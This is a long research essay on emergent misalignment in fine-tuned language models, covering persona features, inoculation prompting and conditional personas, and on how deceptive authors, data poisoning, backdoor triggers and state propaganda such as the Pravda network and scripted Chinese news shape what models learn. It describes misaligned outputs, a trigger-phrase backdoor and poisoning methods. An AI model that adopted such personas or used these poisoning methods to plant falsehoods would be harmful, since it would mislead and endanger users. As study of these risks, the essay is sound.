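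The control has held up only partly. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the model trained on educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions appeared in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, even though the prompt stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers to the class prompt were misaligned. The teacher's request had therefore tied GPT-4.1's harmful behaviour to prompts that resemble the request, rather than making the training harmless. This would be odd if the model had understood that the teacher's purpose was innocent.

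In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found no sign of the original contrast in the answers. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The contrast did appear in the gradients. Nadaf calculated the first update each dataset would make to the model and measured how far it would shift probability from aligned to misaligned answers. The insecure version produced the larger shift for 69% of 75 prompt groups, though the difference was only about 7% of the shift the two versions shared. The request therefore affected what the model began to learn without visibly affecting its later answers, which is somewhat like Kwon's gap between the intent models represent and the intent they act on.

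### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain such results with the persona selection model. In their view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they ask "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

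Bayes's rule gives a simple version of this. For a malicious and a helpful character,

$$\frac{p(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{helpful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(\text{malicious} \mid x)}{p(\text{helpful} \mid x)} \times \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{p(y \mid x, \text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all ordinary jobs, and a helpful programmer does so in 1%. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for the hole, both programmers will nearly always supply it, so the answer barely changes the odds. The persona selection model predicts that training by gradient descent will have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

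The account also covers results that don't involve malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and later stated that the United States has 38 states. The two have little in common except that a person from the nineteenth century might write both. Alpaca fits the same pattern, since fine-tuning it to be truthful made it more truthful even on kinds of questions left out of the training data.

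*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it will fully explain the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues themselves discuss some awkward cases. In one, a chat model concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. They suggest that the network was simulating a plausible Assistant badly. That may be right, but if any behaviour unlike a person's can count as poor simulation, it is hard to say what would refute the account.

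### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning selects an existing persona, it should strengthen representations that the network already had. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these representations in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first tested whether training on data other than insecure code also causes broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the areas made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money.

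The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what fine-tuning had changed. This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased after fine-tuning on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the most effective one "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

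Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or mentioned DAN, a character users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. The reward is a single number, so the model couldn't have picked up malice from the style of someone else's answers, as it might in ordinary fine-tuning. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

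The toxic-persona feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that could account for the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

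These results are good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the network learned in pretraining. They are weaker evidence that the network models authors, because someone who isn't villainous may have written a villain's lines. The same ambiguity applies to Moskvoretskii and colleagues' evil direction. It doesn't count against the persona selection model, which requires only that the network represent characters, but it limits what the features show about what a model infers about a document's author.

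### Giving a reason during training

The educational control suggests that a developer who has to train on data containing some bad behaviour could use a suitable prompt to keep that behaviour from affecting the rest of the Assistant's character. Two groups proposed this in 2025 under the name "inoculation prompting". Marks and colleagues compare it to a school play, where praising a child for playing a bully teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

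Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. After training, the models showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts that left out the instruction. An assistant told to be evil can be expected to write insecure code, so the code is little evidence of how the Assistant behaves otherwise.

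A toy experiment suggests an explanation that doesn't involve intent. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but hardly any briefer. Brevity isn't a sign of bad character, but asking for it made short answers likely from the start, so training had little effect on length. For a training token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$, which is about a tenth as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.01.

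In some cases, the prompt made the model show more of a trait than the training answers did, which predicted that training would reduce the trait. The gradient explanation and inference about an author both account for this, and the experiment can't separate them. Training may simply pull the model back towards the data. But the training answers are also evidence about their author, since someone who writes a medium-length answer when told to be extremely brief is probably long-winded by nature.

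Nadaf provides some evidence that inoculation does more than weaken learning. Compared with a scrambled prompt of the same length, an inoculation prompt made the first update push less towards misaligned answers. The difference remained when Nadaf compared only the directions of the updates, not their sizes. However, Nadaf didn't train the model to the end to see whether the benefit lasted.

Prompts can also bring the bad behaviour back in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues did this easily with "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless prompts, such as one asking for a direct and honest assistant, produced misaligned answers in inoculated models but not in the original model.

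Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the format used for those 90. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. It also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character, though the rates varied widely between runs. A model that treated the instruction as the reason for the behaviour should not claim to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, so the model seems to have partly learned to respond to the instruction's wording.

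Mixing bad data with good has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code together with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the standard questions. They did this with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as Python.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
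|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

They suggest that the models learned "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This is compatible with author inference, because a model can better predict a corpus with two kinds of author if it learns which contexts each kind writes in. But if they are right, the Assistant's character is much less unified than the school play suggests.

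### Text about AI systems

A model can also learn about the Assistant from what other people write about AI. Many stories feature machines that turn on their makers, and Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to resemble them to some extent, because a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

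These documents can change what a model expects of an AI character, as the persona selection model predicts. They can also teach it more directly what an AI does in situations like those in the tests, without any idea of a character. Marks and colleagues cite a narrower experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. It acted on a description of itself, but adding type hints is a coding habit more than a character trait. Tice and colleagues' result would favour the persona explanation more clearly if, for example, documents about an AI's honesty also made the model less inclined to seek power.

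### A general change may be easier to learn

Emergent misalignment might not require the network to infer anything about an author. A network trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice on everything or only on medicine. The second is more complex because the network must also learn to restrict the change to medicine. If both fit the training data equally well, training may produce the simpler one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument by Soligo and colleagues (2026), that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

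The educational control is compatible with this explanation. A chat model is already fairly likely to write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, so training on those examples needs to change the model less, as in the toy experiment with brevity. Both explanations may also be true. A broad change could be easy to learn because the network already has a representation of a malicious character, which is close to what Wang and colleagues suggest.

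Wang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning adds something to the model as well as any wearing away of its safety training. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored only 7% for misalignment at first, because of a few narrow problems, but became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after training on wrong answers. The loss of safety training, which the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests as the cause, is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

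Li and colleagues argue that the effect isn't a change of persona. A model that had simply become evil should be evil about everything, but they found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They measured closeness in the original model's activations for 822 test prompts, across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Distance made no such difference when they used a prompt to make a model play an evil character.

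This correlation counts equally against a wholesale switch of persona and the simplest version of the rival explanation, since a change that doesn't depend on the subject should also apply everywhere. It fits conditional personas better. Some of the correlation may have another source, because in the three bad-advice datasets the nearest prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for bad answers. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem.

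Li and colleagues also tested the effect of format. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same false claims, and insecure code as answers to someone seeking advice. The advice format caused much more misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. They take this as evidence that the effect depends on the form of the data. But format also changes what a text implies about its author, since telling a patient something false is a more obvious way to harm someone than writing a function that returns it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the difference came from the format itself or from the intent the model inferred.

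Their analysis of directions is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Wang and colleagues' feature worked across all their misaligned models, including those trained on code, so the two results conflict unless differences in the models or methods explain them.

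Nadaf tested author inference directly against the rival explanation. He had a model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so differences in its activations reflected the description. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he used these differences to find a small set of persona directions. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

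This is the best causal evidence that a representation of the speaker is involved, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The model may have lost the ability to play any bad character, leaving it nothing to generalise from. Nadaf worked alone and tested one model.

He also spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. If the model is inferring a character, bad advice on medicine, finance, sport and code should be stronger evidence of general malice than the same amount on medicine alone. The log probability of misaligned answers rose by more than the sum of the changes in four separately trained models, but the excess was only about a tenth of the total. When he also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, the combined effect was smaller than the sum, and the rate of misaligned answers didn't clearly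 increase.

Some of the evidence for a persona switch may come from carelessly built datasets. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 good examples, which looks like a switch back to an existing persona. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. This doesn't show that length explains Wang and colleagues' result, but fast recovery is poor evidence for a persona unless researchers control for such differences.

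Harmful training could also damage a network's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this collapse from a change in the Assistant's character. The paper proposes running harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that keeps the model's questionnaire answers for various personas close to the original model's. If the Assistant still became malicious, collapse couldn't be the whole explanation.

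A variation on the educational control would separate author inference from the gradient explanation more directly. Users would ask for insecure code to teach a class in one dataset and to break into a neighbour's accounts in the other. Researchers could word the requests so that the original model was equally likely to write the code in both. The model would then have the same amount to learn from each dataset, but only the second would show an assistant knowingly helping someone do harm.

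## Recovering intended meaning when some authors deceive

A man who sells supplements writes on his website that a new vaccine causes cancer. He has no evidence for this and doesn't believe it. A reader might want to know what the sentence means, what the man is trying to do, or whether the vaccine causes cancer. The sentence means what it would mean in a medical journal, the man wants readers to believe it so that they will be frightened and buy more of his pills, and the vaccine doesn't cause cancer.

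A reader who understands the lie distinguishes all of these. If the sentence only meant "buy my pills", it wouldn't frighten anyone. The seller could also deceive people without writing anything false, since "None of our customers has developed cancer" may be true of a shop that opened last week.

A language model could likewise infer what a text means without inferring the author's aim or whether the text is true. Deceptive authors have reason to hide their aims but not the meaning of their words, because a lie works only on readers who understand it. Training on their text also rewards a model for predicting falsehoods.

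### Why theories of meaning rely on sincerity

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners interpret what speakers say by assuming the speakers are cooperating. A cooperative speaker says what he believes, gives as much information as is needed and no more, and stays relevant. This explains how the new shop misleads people. Readers assume the remark about customers is worth making, so they infer that the shop has had many customers for a long time.

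David Lewis asked what makes a community speak one language rather than another, since people could pair the same sounds with endlessly many meanings. His answer, in "Languages and Language" (1975), was a convention of truthfulness and trust. Members mostly try to say only what is true in their language, and mostly believe what others say in it. If people said "It's raining" as often in sunshine as in rain, nothing would connect the sentence with rain. The convention can survive some lies as long as they are exceptions.

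Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary and can observe only which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, so the interpreter must infer two unknowns from one observation. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things and uses that assumption to work out the meanings.

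None of these theories requires everyone to be honest about everything. The supplement seller lies about one thing, but he uses "cancer" the way doctors do, and he takes for granted that vaccines are injected, that cancer is a disease and that people want to avoid it. A corpus with many pages like his would still contain plenty of sincere usage for learning what words mean, though it could be much less useful for learning whether the vaccine is safe.

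But a language model lacks some of the evidence that these theories assume an interpreter has. Davidson's interpreter can see that it is raining when a speaker accepts the sentence "It is raining", but a text predictor gets only the sentence. Bender and Koller (2020) argued from this gap that training only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it.

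### Entailment from honest authors

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, replied that authors' aims leave traces of meaning in the text itself. They focused on entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

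Their simplest result assumes that authors choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx).$$

In other words, $x$ entails $y$ if an author who has just written $x$ is as likely to add $y$ as to repeat $x$.

Suppose that equal numbers of authors believe that John has one, two and three cats. At each step, an author chooses with equal probability between stopping and writing any of "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three" that he believes. Everyone who writes "at least two" also believes "at least one", so he is equally likely to write either next. But some of those who write "at least one" believe that John has only one cat, so after "at least one", authors are only 41% as likely to write "at least two" as to repeat "at least one". These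 probabilities are enough to infer that "at least two" entails "at least one" but not the reverse, without knowing how many cats John has.

The theorem depends on what authors believe, whether or not they are right, and Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that their assumption allows a corpus full of sincere falsehoods. The theorem also requires authors to disagree, because every possible state of belief must have some chance of occurring. If everyone believed that John had three cats, "at least two" would follow "at least one" as often as a repetition did, and the test would wrongly find an entailment in both directions. Contradictions in a mixed-author corpus therefore help make meanings recoverable, even though they make it harder to learn what is true.

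By the same reasoning, a consistent liar interferes little with meaning. If an author knows that John has one cat but writes throughout as if John had three, the text is indistinguishable from that of an honest author who believes John has three. The liar changes the proportion of the corpus that reflects each state of belief, and the theorem holds for any proportions in which every state has some share. A liar who wrote "at least two" and then "none" could disrupt the test, but liars have good reason to avoid contradicting themselves.

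Real authors don't recite their beliefs at random, so Merrill and colleagues also proved a result for speakers modelled on Grice's account. These speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less to produce. With $w$ for what the author believes, an author who has written $x$ adds $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big),$$

where $I$ is the information that $y$ adds for a listener who has already absorbed $x$, $c$ is the cost, such as length, and $\alpha$ is the weight on information. If \$ marks the end of a text, then

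$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

If $x$ entails $y$, saying $y$ after $x$ adds no information, just as repeating $y$ adds none, so both ratios depend only on the effort of saying $y$.

This requires an ideal model with the exact probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences in a corpus of about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require a corpus about 10 million times as large. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also needs the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. This happens so rarely that training does little to improve the network's estimate of it. In a simulation with three possible states of the world and seven sentences, even a simple model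 based on sequences of three sentences could distinguish entailment better than chance.

Merrill and colleagues claim only that an ideal model encodes meaning in the sense of which sentences entail which, so their result answers only part of Bender and Koller's argument. A model could learn that having two cats entails having one without anything connecting the word "cat" to actual cats. For the supplement seller's page, the entailments would include that a vaccine that causes cancer isn't safe. A model needs to represent this to continue the page sensibly, and it can do so without any evidence about the vaccine.

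### The same test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the second test to models trained on real text, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They computed

$$\log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

for pairs of sentences that people had already labelled for entailment. The theory predicts a score near zero when $x$ entails $y$ and higher scores otherwise. On all four of their general datasets, the score did distinguish the two better than chance, but the relationship was the wrong way round. Entailed sentences had higher scores.

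Models that were better at predicting text generally did better on this reversed test. One model, Pythia-12B, improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. The models had therefore learned something connected with entailment, but the theory was wrong about how it would show up in the probabilities. The original test still worked better for sentences that depended on "and" and "or".

The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched documents for sentences entailed by the previous five, and found that these made up at least 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. If speakers always avoided redundancy, no more than a few sentences in 100,000 would be of this kind. Real authors summarize, explain and draw conclusions, which a perfectly efficient speaker would never do for a perfectly attentive listener.

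The researchers needed human labels to discover that their test was reversed. Someone with the corpus, the model and the theory but no labels would have seen the scores fall into two overlapping groups and called the wrong one "entailment". The same problem arises with truth, and it is worse there.

### Which group of authors is truthful

Andreas's network could tell A-type authors from B-type authors, but nothing in the encyclopedia indicated which type was right, and a million more articles wouldn't have helped. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of a corpus comes from one group of authors and the rest from another. The probability of a text $x$ is

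$$p(x) = \pi\, q_1(x) + (1 - \pi)\, q_2(x).$$

Swapping the labels "truthful" and "untruthful" between the two groups does not change the right-hand side, so both labellings fit the corpus equally well, as they did in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic.

A model can predict text well without this label, but developers need it if they want the model to answer as the truthful group would, and users need it if they want to know which group an answer came from. The groups differ in ways that a model can observe, such as size and style, so one could attach the label to one of these differences, but only with a reason to think that the difference correlates with truthfulness.

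Agreement among authors can be evidence that a claim is true, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. If three authors each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven authors, it is right 92% of the time. If ten of the eleven copied the eleventh, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

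Copying on this scale occurs in real training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with such passages ranged from about 3% to 24%.

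Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread across other sites, so a model that counted websites would treat copies of one script as agreement among many authors. Waight and colleagues could detect the copying from the shared wording, but this would have been much harder if people had paraphrased the articles.

Agreement can also result from silencing people who disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language web pages. They reasoned that most of these pages are produced under Russian law, which suppresses some views, so near-unanimity on certain subjects is weak evidence of what Russian speakers think. More text from the remaining authors cannot correct for this, even if they write independently.

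Consistency is weaker evidence of truth than agreement is. True statements are always compatible with one another, but so are the statements in a good novel, and Krestnikov's small models mostly learned a consistent false rule as readily as the correct one. Consistency does make some lies harder to sustain. Someone who claims that a common drug is poisonous has to explain why millions of patients take it safely, while little existing text would contradict the same claim about a drug that few people have written about.

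Predictive success is more promising when the corpus covers later events. If one website forecasts a storm and another forecasts sunshine, the next day's reports support one of them, and over many forecasts a model could learn whose claims fit what people write afterwards. But the corpus contains only reports of events, so an author who controls the reports can make his own predictions appear correct. And for many disputed claims, no one reports a later event that would test them.

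Human labels are the most direct way to tell which group of authors is truthful, and very few are needed. If two groups contradict each other on everything and a checker is right 90% of the time, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the group it supports by nine. Three labels supporting the same group turn even odds into 729 to 1. This may partly explain why Alpaca became more truthful after fine-tuning on a small number of true answers. Labels can also apply to whole websites. For example, TildeOpen's developers cite a list of domains that Latvia's media regulator had linked to Russian state-controlled media.

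However, a few labels can cover every claim only if the group that is right about the claims people have checked is also right about the ones they haven't. This is a reasonable assumption about honest experts, but a careful deceiver would try to exploit it.

### The author who lies about one thing

Imagine that the supplement seller now sets up a medical reference site and copies the style, citations and accuracy of the best ones. Every page is correct except one, which denies a drug's dangerous side effect. He is an imitator, a deceptive author who copies the habits of reliable authors.

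Let $m$ be the share of text about this drug that comes from imitators like him, and let $e$ be everything on the page before the false claim. If the imitation is perfect, $e$ is equally probable whether an honest author or an imitator wrote it. Bayes's rule then leaves the odds where they started, so

$$p(\text{imitator} \mid e) = m.$$

If imitators always tell the lie at this point and honest authors never do, the best possible predictor gives the lie a probability of

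$$m \times 1 + (1 - m) \times 0 = m.$$

The probability a model gives to a lie depends on the imitators' share of the text on that subject, which can be large even if their share of the whole corpus is tiny. Imitators might write 1% of the text about a common drug. The model would then give the lie a probability of about 1%, and a chatbot that always gave the most probable answer would never repeat it. If imitators write 90% of the text about an obscure drug, the lie gets a probability of about 90%, and the same chatbot would repeat it every time.

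Reading more of the text before the lie doesn't help distinguish an imitator from an honest author, because both are equally accurate up to that point. In the mixture of careful and careless authors, each true statement made it more likely that the author was reliable. If the imitator were more accurate than honest authors, who make occasional mistakes, a long run of true statements would even be slight evidence that the author was an imitator.

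A model that predicts the lie in this way may still correctly represent what the sentence means and what a reader is supposed to conclude, but it can't learn the imitator's motive. Merrill and colleagues proved that an ideal model encodes any semantic relation as long as some text is more probable under one candidate meaning than under the other. A perfect imitator's motive doesn't meet the equivalent condition, because an honest author would be just as likely to write the same text.

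Real imitators leave small clues. Suppose some habit makes each sentence 5% more probable from an honest author than from an imitator. The difference is imperceptible in a single sentence, but over 60 sentences it multiplies the odds of honesty by about 19. On an honest page about the obscure drug, the probability of the lie would then fall from 90% to about 33%. A model can learn to recognize such a habit from the corpus, but it still needs outside evidence to tell which kind of page contains the lies.

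The calculation also treats each subject in isolation. A model that has learned how related drugs work might assign a low probability to the denial of the side effect, whatever authors write about this drug. And if many imitators each lied about a different drug, honest authors and the other imitators would outnumber each one, because imitators write accurately about everything except the drug they lie about. Deception is dangerous when the deceivers share a lie or when few other authors write about the subject.

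### Medical misinformation and trigger phrases

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted falsehoods in a copy of a standard training dataset to test the effect. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

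Both results fit the imitator example. The planted text should make the model worse only on the subjects it covers, and a general benchmark would rarely test those. In Alber and colleagues' supplementary counts for the dataset, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent medical terms, and the names of particular medications were among the rarest, so a tiny fraction of the whole dataset can be a large fraction of the text about one medication. But the overall increase of 4.8% doesn't show whether the rare subjects were affected more than the common ones, which would be the real test of the example.

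The same team checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check works because the database's reliability doesn't depend on the training text. But it can't help with a relationship that nobody has entered, a limit it shares with any human label.

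In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise any of them, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This does not show that 250 documents could teach a large model that a vaccine causes cancer.

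The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and didn't teach them a claim. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally. Honest authors never use the phrase, so in the terms of the imitator example, the attackers wrote 100% of the text on the subject. This is probably why more clean text didn't dilute the effect, since none of it showed anything else that could follow the phrase. With vaccines, by contrast, every additional honest page on the subject reduces the liar's share of the text.

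In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on a small, biased set of texts so that an ordinary subject, rather than an unusual phrase, triggered a uniform opinion. They also proposed detecting such opinions by looking for subjects on which a model is very sure of an answer that other models don't share. This method flagged 9 of 12 sensitive topics across five families of models. Because it compares models with one another, it would miss a falsehood that all of them had absorbed from the same web pages. It also can't distinguish a planted opinion from one that a developer's choices produced by accident.

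### The dispute over the Pravda network

Deliberate campaigns on the open web provide a less controlled test. A network of about 150 websites called Pravda republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers, and another 18.2% of answers were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*.

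Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, though the rate was 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 8% cited a Pravda site, including some of the answers that supported the false claim, but just four answers used such a site to support a falsehood. About a third of the answers that cited the network presented its claims as one side of conflicting reports.

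Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions. Their own audit is also limited, since its 416 answers come from only 13 questions asked on one day in April 2025. The choice of questions could explain much of the difference between the two audits' results.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures to "data voids", subjects on which good sources have published little. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 responded to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 to the researchers' own questions about details found only in Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

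The imitator example suggests otherwise. A deliberate campaign should succeed mainly in data voids, where it supplies most of the text. We would expect the failures to be concentrated in obscure questions whether someone set out to fill the gap or the chatbot merely found nothing better. Lawfare takes roughly this position, blaming some failures on unintended exposure and others on deliberate seeding. The low overall rate is better evidence for Alyukov and colleagues' main conclusion that ordinary users will rarely see these claims.

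Neither audit reveals much about training. The chatbots could search the web, so a false answer might have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved rather than from its training data. Researchers could separate these two sources by asking the same questions with search turned off. They could also check whether the network began to publish on a subject before anyone else had covered it. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits.

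### Scripted news and borrowed reputations

Waight and colleagues did test training, by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The effect therefore depended on more than the language or the events in the news.

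A favourable answer isn't necessarily false. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, and the model trained on scripted articles said no, citing the "people's democracy". The second model could be expressing a different view of the facts or using the word "democracy" differently. A single lie leaves the separation between meaning and truth intact, but that separation is less secure if enough authors apply the word to one-party rule. Lewis's convention then starts to shift, and a campaign can change what a model takes words to mean as well as what it predicts people will claim.

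The evidence about commercial models is less direct. On the study's website, Waight and colleagues report that nine people, without knowing which answer was which, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. These comparisons can't rule out that people who write in a country's language tend to think better of its government, and Waight and colleagues base their conclusion on all their studies together.

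The state's share of the text can be largest in languages with little text overall. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. The share could be even higher for political subjects, as it was in Chinese. A model may then answer a Uyghur speaker's questions about politics the way it answers questions about the obscure drug, even if it answers an English speaker accurately.

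Instead of building a reputation, deceptive authors can also write where others already have one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders add to ordinary websites and follows it through the filtering developers apply before training. The planted text strongly affected pretrained models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. A claim that a model might have discounted on a Pravda site then appears in the words of a sincere and usually careful author.

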